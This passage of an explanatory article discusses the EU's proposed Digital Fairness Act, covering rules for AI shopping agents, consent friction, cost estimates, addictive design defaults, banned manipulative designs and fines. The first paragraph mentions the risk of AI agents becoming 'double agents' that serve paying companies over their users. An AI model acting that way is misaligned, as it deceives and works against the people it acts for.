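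This arrangement gives people the right to decide without forcing everyone to use it in the same way. Making people choose also avoids the effect Bambauer and Risch found in their survey, where many respondents kept the option they started with. Dolejš (2026) reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch sees the duty to disclose payments as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

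The rules would add more friction for some people than for others. William Fry's lawyers point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking for confirmation. People who can't afford a subscription would spend more time confirming purchases. They might also learn to press "confirm" without reading, as phone users did with privacy warnings, and lose much of the protection. The agent rules don't cover financial services, so an agent that chose someone's home insurance wouldn't have to offer these settings.

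The Commission estimates that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU, including the value of time lost. The estimate covers the whole package, which also deals with matters such as subscription traps and fake claims that products are about to sell out, so it doesn't show what human customer service alone would be worth. It also doesn't subtract what companies would spend on complying, including the wages of any additional staff.

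Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. The main example is addictive design, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. Companies would mostly have to give users a way to turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tiresome and people then blamed the law.

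The history of the non-profiled feed supports this fear, since a Dutch court had to order Meta to stop switching users back. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Those respondents already wanted regulation, so the figure can't show what most Europeans prefer. But someone who enjoys autoplay would need only a few seconds to turn it on once, whereas someone trying to cut down may not get round to finding the switch.

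Other parts of the proposal would protect people without requiring any effort from them. It would ban ten manipulative designs, including deliberately complicated ways to refuse an offer and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with €500 million in turnover, that is up to €30 million, compared with California's $5,000 for an initial violation. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after it enters into force.
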